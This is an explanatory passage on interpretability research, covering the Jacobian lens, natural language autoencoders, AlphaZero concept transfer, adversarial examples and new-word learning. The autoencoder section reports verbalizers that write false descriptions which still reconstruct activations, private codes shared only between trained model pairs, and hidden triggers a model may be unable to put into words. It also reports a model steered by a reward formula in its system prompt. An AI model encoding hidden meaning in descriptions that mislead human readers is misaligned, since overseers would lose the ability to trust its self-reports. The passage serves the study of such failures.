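The J-space part of an activation is small, never accounting for more than 10% of the variance after the researchers subtracted what an equal number of random directions would explain. *J-Space* (2026), a plain-language article about the method, notes that this does not mean the J-space takes up 10% of the model's dimensions or holds 10% of its information.

The J-space also holds only a small part of the model's representation of any one concept. Gurnee and colleagues prompted the model with "Tell me about [concept]", recorded its activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They used the result as the concept's representation and looked for the 16 token directions that best matched it. Those directions accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of its variance.

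To find out which part affects what the model reports, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They replaced the representation of the model's choice, such as soccer, with that of another item, such as rugby. The new item always started outside the model's ten most likely answers, and a swap counted as a success if it moved that item into the top five. All the changes were the same size.

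| What the researchers swapped | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| The lens's own token directions | 88% |
| The part of the concept's representation inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part outside the J-space | 5% |

Even the 5% seems to depend on the J-space. It fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed, so that later layers could not restore the new concept there.

This result is partly built into the method. The lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's output, so we should expect them to influence which word the model writes. The evidence is stronger for concepts the model uses without writing, such as "spider" in the question about legs. In 90 prompts of this kind, the J-space part typically held 10% to 15% of the variance of the unspoken concept's representation. Swapping that part produced the answer matching the new concept in 61% of cases.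 Swapping the rest did so in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the J-space values stayed fixed.

Other tasks hardly involve the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

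In another test, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width and broke its own lines in about the right place. To do this it had to keep track of the line's length, but numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked how long the line was. The lens can therefore miss information the model is using, even when that information is as easy to put into words as "forty-six characters".

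### Concepts that take several tokens

The lens names only single tokens, so it shows "prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads) as "prompt" and "injection", and a person has to notice that the two belong together. Sometimes it shows only one piece. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of "photo", which could be the start of "photoperiodism" (an organism's response to the length of the day) or of many other words.

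Averaging the directions for the pieces would give "black hole" and "hole black" the same direction, so it doesn't solve the problem. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes two extensions that Gurnee and colleagues proposed. The Template Lens constructs a direction for each phrase on a list that researchers prepare in advance. The Oracle Lens trains additional models to write phrases and turn them back into directions, which takes more work but doesn't require a list.

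Gong and colleagues offer an alternative that takes less compute, the Concept Lens. It treats high-ranking tokens as possible beginnings of phrases and has the model complete them. It then puts each phrase into a fixed prompt and measures how well the resulting activations match the activation under study. In one test, the model had to complete a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To reach the answer, "event horizon", the model should first identify the object as a black hole. The Concept Lens ranked "black hole" first, while the ordinary lens ranked "black" eighth.

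The researchers tested the method on 2,400 prompts with five models. On average, it ranked the right phrase among its top ten entries for 36.6% of the prompts, compared with 21.7% for the Template Lens. Starting from the tokens of a different lens raised the method's figure to 54.5%. Most of the failures occurred because the method never proposed the right phrase. When the researchers added the phrase to the candidates themselves, it reached the top ten for 80% to 99% of prompts, depending on the model and the lens, so the activation usually contained enough information to recognise the phrase.

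Gurnee and colleagues could not make sense of the top tokens at some positions. These tokens may be noise from the averaging, pieces of concepts with longer names, or something real that the researchers failed to recognise. A list of tokens, like a set of feature labels, also leaves out how the concepts fit together. For example, the list "spider", "legs", "eight" does not show that the spider has the legs.

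### Turning an activation into English

Sentences can express such relations, which is one attraction of the natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026. It uses two copies of the model. The first, called the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and describes it in four or five short passages. The second, called the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from this text alone, and keeps only the model's layers up to the one that produced the activation.

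Training tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. The double bars stand for the distance between them, so the loss is the average squared distance. To make the result easier to interpret, the researchers convert it into the fraction of variance explained:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

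The symbol h̄ is the average activation. If guessing h̄ every time gives an average squared error of 10, and the autoencoder gives an error of 3, the fraction is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

The training has two stages. Untrained copies of the model write nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, so the first stage gives them examples to imitate. The researchers cut off a text at a random point and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to produce this description from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the description. After this stage, the reconstructions explain about 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations.

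In the second stage, the two models train together without Claude's descriptions. A training step works roughly as follows:

1. The verbalizer writes several different descriptions of an activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each one into a reconstruction.
3. The verbalizer receives a higher reward for descriptions that led to smaller errors, and becomes more likely to write similar ones.
4. The reconstructor adjusts its settings to reduce its own error on the same descriptions.

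A penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving too far from the style it learned in the warm start. For three Claude models, this stage raised the fraction to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Training rewards the verbalizer for better reconstructions, whether or not its descriptions are true or even readable. Only the warm start and the penalty favour ordinary English. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving.

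### Editing the description

If a description captures something the model uses, changing the description should let researchers change the model's behaviour predictably. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

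The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's real activation at that point. With a large enough change, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

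Replacing the model's activation outright with the one reconstructed from the edited text did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The same method did change the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5, using an autoencoder for the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning. The failure in Opus may therefore come from using the wrong layer or from an inaccurate reconstruction.

Adding the word "mouse" to the description might also make the model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and applied the difference as before. The model then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit did not include any particular answer. The model's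 behaviour in this setting was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, so the experiment is only a demonstration.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured what the model believed about its reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, think a weaker conclusion is safer. They accept that the state influences the choice, but say it might be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, any of which could respond to the edit in the same way.

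### False descriptions that work

Researchers who repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, tested how much a good reconstruction depends on true descriptions. They trained one autoencoder normally and another with warm-start descriptions in which they had told Claude to make every statement false. A language model then split each autoencoder's descriptions of new texts into separate claims and judged whether each claim was true of the text.

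| Warm-start descriptions | Variance explained after warm start | Variance explained after full training | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended up almost equally good at reconstruction, although one wrote almost nothing true. Full training also improved the normal autoencoder's reconstructions but made its text less truthful.

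Training does remove some useless material. In another version, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description, and it disappeared within 100 training iterations. Descriptions have a length limit, and an identical sentence in every description takes up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart. A false statement that varies with the text can help, so the same pressure does not remove it.

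A few true details may account for most of the result. Even when Claude was told to write only falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly. A description normally ends with a paragraph about the last token, and an autoencoder whose warm start used only this paragraph reached 0.67. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found something similar with a different small model, Qwen3-8B. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the original text, without a description, reached 0.64. An autoencoder that could read the activations at 12 positions reached about 0.8, and its descriptions contained long runs of words copied from the text.

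The false statements could also follow a pattern. Suppose Claude tends to describe recipes as texts about dogs. The reconstructor can learn that "dogs" means a recipe and get accurate information from the false description, but a human reader who doesn't know this code will think the text is about dogs.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes like this in small artificial systems, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on some false statements. A second reconstructor that had not trained with the same verbalizer hardly depended on these statements but still used the true ones. The codes were therefore private to the verbalizer and reconstructor that had trained together.

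Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their Claude autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information does not depend much on exact wording or order. This is good evidence against a code based on unusual phrasing, but weaker evidence against the "dogs" kind of code, because a French translation would still be about dogs.

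The Claude autoencoders also produce much more truthful descriptions than the small Qwen one. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about specific details. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records might correctly identify the subject but name a source that the text never mentions. The two studies used different judges, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but the gap is large. Yet the Opus autoencoder explained less of the variance than the Qwen one (0.61 against 0.70), so a better reconstruction score does not guarantee a more truthful description.

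True claims tend to help reconstruction somewhat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and that deleting a related falsehood hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstructor responds to closeness rather than truth. A false claim about the right dynasty points to nearly the right activation, so it gets nearly the same reward as a true one.

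Dingeto also examined a published autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, replacing one specific claim at a time in its descriptions with a false alternative. Only about 2% of the 1,517 claims made a detectable difference to the reconstruction when changed. This is a lower limit, since the test often missed information known to be in the activation. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm to the reconstruction, but hiding their content words ruined it. The reconstruction score therefore seems to depend mostly on the general subject of a text. Many of the specific facts were apparently not in the activation, so the verbalizer was filling them in.

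A true description may identify an activation without explaining what it does. In Šekrst and Geld's example, a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it represents Texas as an intermediate step before answering "Austin". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first suggests why the model was representing it. A reconstructor that needed only to find Texas could do equally well with either description.

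### Why variance is not meaning

Variance depends on how strongly a network represents something, not on how many concepts are involved, so explaining 10% or 70% of the variance doesn't show that people have words for that share of what is inside a model.

Suppose an activation contains ten independent yes-or-no concepts, each stored in its own number and equally likely to be present or absent. The first number is either −9 or 9, and the other nine are each either −1 or 1. Each number has a mean of zero, so its variance is its average squared value, which is 81 for the first and 1 for each of the others. The total variance is 90.

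| What a description includes | Share of concepts | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first concept | 10% | 90% |
| Only the other nine | 90% | 10% |

Each concept is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so the description in the second row also conveys nine times as much information as the one in the first row. The first concept might record something routine, such as whether the token is a punctuation mark, while one of the others records whether the user is joking. A description that left out that concept would lose about 1% of the variance, but it might omit the only thing a reader wanted to know.

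In the Jacobian lens research, 6% to 7% of a concept's variance carried most of its influence on the model's reports. The remaining 93% or so was still part of the representation of a concept that the researchers had named themselves, so it was not made up of nameless concepts. The researchers also found that sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space mostly deal with grammar and low-level bookkeeping. Linguists can describe much of this, even if no single token does.

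The missing 20% to 40% in the Claude autoencoders is just as hard to interpret. It may include things that English cannot express, but also exact details that would not fit into a short description, true statements that the reconstructor failed to use, and patterns that the verbalizer never learned to report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that some information may be "unverbalizable", such as a hidden trigger trained into a model. The model may be unable to put the trigger into words even though other methods can detect it. That would limit what the model can report, but people might still describe the trigger easily once they found it.

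The 60% to 80% that the autoencoders recover also includes content that the descriptions don't name. When a description quotes the input text, the reconstructor, which is also a language model, can work out much of what the original model would have computed from that text. A description that only copied the text might therefore score highly without telling a reader anything about how the model interpreted it.

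The two methods' percentages also aren't directly comparable. The J-space figure is for a sum of up to about 25 token directions, after subtracting a random baseline. The autoencoder can write up to 500 tokens, and its reconstructor can combine them in any way it has learned. English sentences probably capture more than a list of tokens, but the gap between 10% and 70% doesn't measure how much more.

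Checking for particular facts is a better test of whether meaning survives. Bazzani and Mossing took texts whose writers' age group, historical period or native language they knew, and removed any that gave the answer away. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify these facts, once from the text and once from an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations as it read the text. The model did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried. The descriptions therefore contained real information that the model had registered but could not reliably report when asked about the text directly.

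In the first 100 training iterations, scores improved on every test that Bazzani and Mossing tracked. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying a text's historical period and less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem. The researchers suggest that details that help the reconstructor more may replace facts that help a human reader.

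They also tried rewarding the verbalizer directly for true claims and penalizing it for false ones. Doing this for the last fifty iterations of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate and did little harm otherwise, except that the verbalizer became less likely to detect concepts the researchers had inserted. When they penalized false claims throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, but mainly because its descriptions became vague. For example, one text announced an event held by a university's Korean language programme. The ordinary autoencoder described it as a presentation by a student organisation at UC Berkeley promoting a Korean club in Chicago, while the one trained with the penalty produced "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation".

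## Have people learned concepts from machines that had no human name?

People often learn a concept from examples before anyone can describe it, so they might learn a machine's concepts the same way. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first released in 2023). AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. The researchers looked inside it for ideas missing from human games, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards, but the study was too small to show how much of the improvement came from learning new concepts.

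Much of what AlphaZero learned is familiar. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the network's activations, even though it was trained without human games. Schut and colleagues, including Been Kim, were interested in the rest, which Kim labels M − H in her diagram.

### Finding a concept without a name

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation that AlphaZero rated best and compared it with one it had rated lower. If the better line works by increasing something, such as the activity of White's pieces, then the direction for that concept should have a higher value along the better line. They therefore looked for a list of numbers v that satisfies

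v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

where z⁺(t) is the network's activation after t moves of the better line, z⁻(t) is the same for the worse line, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. Among the lists that qualify, the method prefers one with small numbers, most of them zero. (A list of nothing but zeros would also satisfy the formula, so the search needs some further condition to exclude it.)

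Suppose each activation had only three numbers. The activations along the better line are [4, 1, 7] and then [2, 3, 8], and those along the worse line are [5, 1, 3] and then [1, 4, 6]. Only the third number is higher in the better line at both steps, so [0, 0, 1] is a candidate concept. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and many directions would pass this test by chance. The researchers added worse lines that branch off at later moves to reduce this risk.

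They searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale of chess strength, so it would expect to score about 61% against the weaker one. The differences between them must have developed late in training, when AlphaZero was already very strong.

### Filtering the candidates

Many of the candidate concepts were useless or already known. To find useful ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether another network could learn them. For each concept, they collected new positions that fitted it and picked a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on others. Students trained on a concept's own examples improved more than students trained on random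 positions from AlphaZero's games.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers attribute this to the 20% limit on what the student could already know, so the removed concepts were not necessarily impossible to teach.

The next filter was for novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and found the main directions in each set of activations. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it better than the human ones did at every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

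The novelty filter measures what people play, which can differ from what they know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it because it looks too risky. Because of the teachability filter, the researchers tested people only on concepts that a network had already learned from examples, so the results cannot be used to estimate what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

### Four grandmasters

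All four players have held world championship titles and rank in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

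| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. (The published gain for player 4 is 6 points, which would be right for a score of 7 out of 16.) The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did the same on three and got worse on two.

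Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. But if each concept is one observation, the published counts imply a standard error of at least about 0.32. A cruder check is to count only the direction of the changes. If improvement and decline were equally likely, at least eight of the ten concepts that changed would improve about 5% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but one or two different answers from a single player would have noticeably changed these results.

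The cause is harder to identify. The puzzles before and after were different, and one set may have been easier. The players may also have got used to the format, or noticed that the answer was usually a strange-looking move and started searching for one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this last possibility, but think players at this level are less susceptible because they look for unusual ideas anyway.

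The experiment could have settled much of this with a control group of other grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then took the same final test. The researchers made this comparison for the student networks but not for the people. Few players are this strong, and each puzzle took a long time, so the researchers preferred to give each player different concepts, which meant that no concept was tested on more than one person. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

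Go provides better-controlled evidence that people learn from such programs. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players with access to an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero improved significantly, while players in the Korean army, who had no access, did not. Practice alone therefore probably doesn't explain the improvement. But the comparison doesn't isolate any particular concept, and players may have memorised good moves without understanding the ideas behind them.

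### A bishop that goes the long way round

In one of the puzzles, White is choosing a ninth move. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, which develops a piece and helps control the centre, as chess teachers recommend. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 instead. Black can chase it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose.

The black pawn is now on h6, which matters five moves later, although White seems to have gained nothing yet. In AlphaZero's main line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, or nine points for six by the usual count. But Black's king has castled behind the moved pawn, and the hole in its defences gives White the better game. If the pawn were still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose.

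Chess players have a name for each part of this plan, including "provoking a weakness" and "queen sacrifice", but AlphaZero combines the parts in a surprising way. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares the sacrifice of a pawn beside White's own king. The grandmaster missed AlphaZero's idea in both puzzles. After studying the solutions, the grandmaster's score on the concept rose from zero to two out of four.

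Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses to gain a long-term advantage and prevent the opponent's plans. That description would fit a large share of good chess games. They admit that it is not clear exactly what the examples have in common, and that such concepts are difficult to describe without oversimplifying them. They also mapped how the concept relates to ones people have already named, and found links to "space" and "recapture", which place the concept roughly but don't define it.

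### Did the players learn AlphaZero's concept?

The players could explain individual plans. One said that the quiet queen move stops a black knight from reaching a good square, protects a pawn and prepares the later sacrifice. They also called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural". But these comments were about particular positions, and it was the researchers who described the concepts.

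Matching AlphaZero's move is weak evidence that a player has the same concept, because two players can choose the same move for different reasons. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a stricter test, using a superhuman chess concept as its example. After being taught the concept, a person predicts its value in a new position, and the researcher compares the prediction with the machine's value. To pass, the person would have to recognise when the concept is absent as well as when it is present. In the grandmaster study, every test position was an example of one of the concepts, so the players never had to make that distinction.

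The results are therefore compatible with several kinds of learning. A player might have acquired something close to AlphaZero's concept, learned a simpler human version that gives the same move about half the time, or learned only to take sacrifices more seriously. Any of these could make someone a better chess player. But for someone who wants to know what AlphaZero represents, an approximation that works in some positions could be misleading in others.

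*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as a rare case in which strategies found by machines have shaped human ones. Learning from machines is easier in games because a player can try a new idea and soon find out whether it wins. Someone trying to learn an arbitrary feature of a language model gets no such feedback unless a researcher measures the feature.

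### Patterns that people overlook

AlphaZero's ideas appear in moves that a strong player can examine, whereas image classifiers also use patterns that people don't normally notice. Researchers have known since 2013 that changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for us to notice can make a classifier mistake a dog for a cat. These altered pictures are called adversarial examples. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the classifier is often responding to patterns that really do help to identify cats. Many researchers had thought such mistakes were a kind of malfunction.

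Ilyas and colleagues tested this with small photographs in ten categories. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, and adjusted the pixels very slightly until an existing classifier classified it as a cat. Then they labelled the picture "cat" and added it to a new training set. A person looking at this set would think nearly all the labels were wrong. They trained a new classifier on it from scratch and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

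| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% |
| Altered, with a random target for each picture | 63.3% |
| Altered, with the next category on the list as the target | 43.7% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time. In the training set for the last row, every dog was labeled "frog". A classifier that had learned what dogs look like to us would therefore call an ordinary dog a frog. To do well on ordinary photographs, the classifier had to learn from the small changes to the pixels, so those changes must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target category.

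Later work has narrowed this conclusion. Also in 2019, Gabriel Goh found that some ordinary, visible patterns had leaked into the version with random targets, though hardly any had leaked into the other version. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled a classifier but were no use for training a new one, so some adversarial examples are just malfunctions. In 2023, Ang Li and colleagues reported that the patterns Ilyas and colleagues had identified were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of pictures. These patterns may therefore be partly a product of how classifiers learn.

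People may be somewhat sensitive to these patterns too. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Participants chose the version altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance, even when the changes were very small. This slight bias in a forced choice doesn't mean that they could describe what they were responding to or use it to sort photographs.

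The experiment suggests that a label can accurately describe what a feature predicts without fully describing what it detects. A feature could predict "dog" very well on ordinary photographs and still depend partly on patterns that have no everyday name.

### A new construction in a proof

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. It concerns puzzles with many variables and constraints, where each constraint links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Subhash Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some solution satisfies nearly all the constraints from puzzles where every solution fails nearly all of them. NP-hard means that an efficient method for doing this would also solve a huge class of problems that most researchers believe have no efficient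 solution. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) summarizes the conjecture as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation will do.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, read the paper on the day of its release. Aaronson (2026) quotes her in *The Mathocalypse* as saying that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a redundant way of writing down a solution, and the test adds random noise to check whether someone wrote the solution honestly. Moshkovitz found that the new code was neither the long code nor the short code, which are both established.

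*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) calls its central device a "latent alphabet gadget". The gadget has a decoder that turns long strings of bits into symbols, and a kind of noise that rarely changes the decoder's output. A majority vote among 101 random bits is a simple example of such a decoder, since flipping one bit changes the result only about 8% of the time. But the same flip always changes whether the number of ones is odd or even. Researchers call these odd-or-even checks linear. The new gadget has a much stronger property than majority voting, because any family of linear checks that is large enough, in a sense the proof makes precise, detects its noise at least one time in eight. An existing theorem then applies without modification.

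Most of the other parts of the proof that Xie lists were already known. Xie found no earlier version of the gadget, but this judgement is provisional and relies on AI readings of the papers. Although the gadget was new to mathematicians, they could express it in their existing language. It now has a name made from existing words, and its definition takes only a few lines of ordinary mathematical notation.

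Mathematicians may not understand the gadget yet. On 7 October, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs in the release, which covered 372 problems, had been understood by anyone. Eleven days later, Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) reported that most of the papers were hard to read even for experts. Lance Fortnow, one of the blog's two authors, had asked Claude for a clearer account of the Unique Games proof and got one. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), on 21 October, Fortnow was still hoping that people, alone or working with AI, would produce simplified versions of the new results. These reports cover only the first two weeks, so they don't show whether mathematicians will eventually understand the gadget well.

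Part of the difficulty is bad writing. Moshkovitz complained that the paper was unclear and its citations confusing, and she had to ask an AI model to assemble the gadget's main properties from claims scattered through the text. People write obscure proofs too. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, an earlier landmark in the same field. Irit Dinur later found a simpler proof, and Moshkovitz suspects that a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a more natural code may also exist.

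Mathematicians have moved faster with another result from the same period. The Komlós conjecture is that, given any number of arrows of length at most 1, you can reverse some of them so that no coordinate of their sum exceeds a fixed limit, whatever the number of dimensions. In November, *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (Hollom, 2026) explained an elementary proof by Karingula and Lovett step by step for other mathematicians. The conjecture had been solved shortly before, in what Hollom calls "a flurry of AI developments".

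The gadget also differs from AlphaZero's concepts in where researchers found it. Schut and colleagues started with a direction inside the network and looked for positions that matched it. The gadget is known only from a model's written output and may not correspond to any single feature inside the model. According to Xie, the model's reasoning summary records that the conjecture came up as a subgoal while the model was working on a different problem. The model could have built the gadget over many steps from familiar ideas about codes, noise and linear algebra, using features that already have good labels. A researcher who read every label correctly at every step could then still miss the new idea, because it would lie in how the steps fit together.

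## Can new words close the gap?

Existing words were enough to name the gadget in the Unique Games proof, but Hewitt and colleagues argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people will need many new ones to understand AI. They propose coining these neologisms and training a language model to use them, and they give a method for the training. Later experiments show that a model can learn a new word from examples, but they hardly test whether people learn anything from the word.

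### Why coin new words?

Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, even for familiar subjects such as sentiment or code quality. They don't try to prove this.

They also argue that an account of a network has to be neither too detailed nor too vague. The network's complete list of calculations is exact, but nobody understands much from reading it. "AlphaZero will give up material for a better position" is easy to understand but too general to help anyone control the program or decide when to trust it. Words that stay in use tend to fall between these extremes. Nobody needs a word for the exact placement of the chairs around one person's table, and a language has only a few words as broad as "thing". Researchers who try to coin reusable words should therefore reach a useful level of detail.

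Familiar names cause another problem. Researchers like finding human-like concepts in networks, and a familiar label makes it easy to believe they have found one. Hewitt and colleagues would therefore write the concept behind OpenAI's "sentiment neuron" as "sentiment" with a subscript M, for "machine", to remind readers that the concept probably differs from human sentiment.

The subscript is only a modest safeguard. It doesn't specify the differences, and readers may soon stop noticing it. A completely unfamiliar name would be less misleading but harder to remember.

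### Would longer descriptions be enough?

The strongest objection to coining new words is that English already has all the words we need. People often learn something new and describe it by combining words they already have. On this view, researchers need better ways to translate activations into descriptions, and nobody understands a concept until someone can describe it.

Much of the evidence so far supports the objection. Two words were enough for "code error", combinations of categories fitted image units better than single categories did, and English speakers usually managed to convey *tiáowèipǐn* without a word for it. A description can also specify how a feature differs from a familiar concept, which a subscript cannot do.

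Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing language may be able to describe any concept, though perhaps only at great length, but argue that long descriptions make communication difficult. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house whenever we wanted to mention one. Short words are also easier to combine, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

This concession leaves a much weaker claim than the paper's title. If every machine concept has a description in existing words, our vocabulary doesn't prevent us from understanding AI, though it may make the work slow. Chess players, for example, would struggle to discuss a game if they had to describe a fork or a pin in full every time, and a long description of one concept may be unusable in an explanation that involves ten. But a new word is worth learning only if people often need it, and someone still has to explain it using old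 words or examples. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean we understand it.

The concession does not weaken the warning about familiar names. But that warning is against careless labels, and a careful description, like a new word, would address it.

The paper considers three other objections. The first is that machines will come to share our concepts as they grow larger. Hewitt and colleagues doubt this because adversarial examples will probably persist, and because machines that outperform us will have learned things we don't know. The second is that researchers should map every feature and circuit exactly. Hewitt and colleagues answer that biologists have mapped the whole nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but that this was not enough to understand it. The third is that the best account of a network would be exact and leave out as little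 as possible. They answer that the right level of detail isn't obvious, since researchers could describe layers, circuits, single units or even atoms, and that leaving out detail is often an advantage in science.

### Teaching a model a new word

A language model begins by looking up each token in a table, which gives a list of numbers called the token's embedding. Neologism learning adds one entry to the table:

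1. Researchers add a new token to the vocabulary. They set its embedding to random numbers or copy the embedding of an existing word.
2. They put the token in ordinary prompts, such as "Give me a ___ answer". They pair each prompt with a chosen response, which shows the intended meaning, and a rejected response, which doesn't.
3. They adjust the new embedding to make the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The rest of the model stays frozen.
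4. Users can then put the token in their own prompts. If they leave it out, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

Training looks for the embedding that makes the average of this loss as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(β(c − r)) − log σ(βc)

Here c is the increase in the log probability of the chosen response since training began, and r is the same for the rejected response. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the researchers set β to 0.2. The first term rewards a growing difference between c and r, and the second rewards making the chosen response more likely.

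At the start, c and r are both 0 and the loss is 1.39. If training makes the chosen response about 150 times more likely (c = 5) and the rejected one about 150 times less likely (r = −5), the loss falls to 0.44. If both become less likely instead, with c = −5 and r = −15, the loss is 1.44, even though c − r is still 10. The first term is the same in both cases, so the difference in loss comes from the second term. In early experiments without the second term, Hewitt and colleagues found that both responses became less likely and the model's writing deteriorated.

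Their main experiments used Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. To teach it a word for keeping to a length, they replaced "ensure" with a new token in instructions such as "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words". The training set had 700 instructions. Ordinary Gemma never reached the requested range on the test instructions, whether 400–600 words or 600–1,000. With the new token, many more responses did. In one example, the ordinary model wrote a 344-word tiramisu recipe when asked for at least 600 words. With the new token, the model wrote one of the right length, partly by adding troubleshooting tips and a conclusion.

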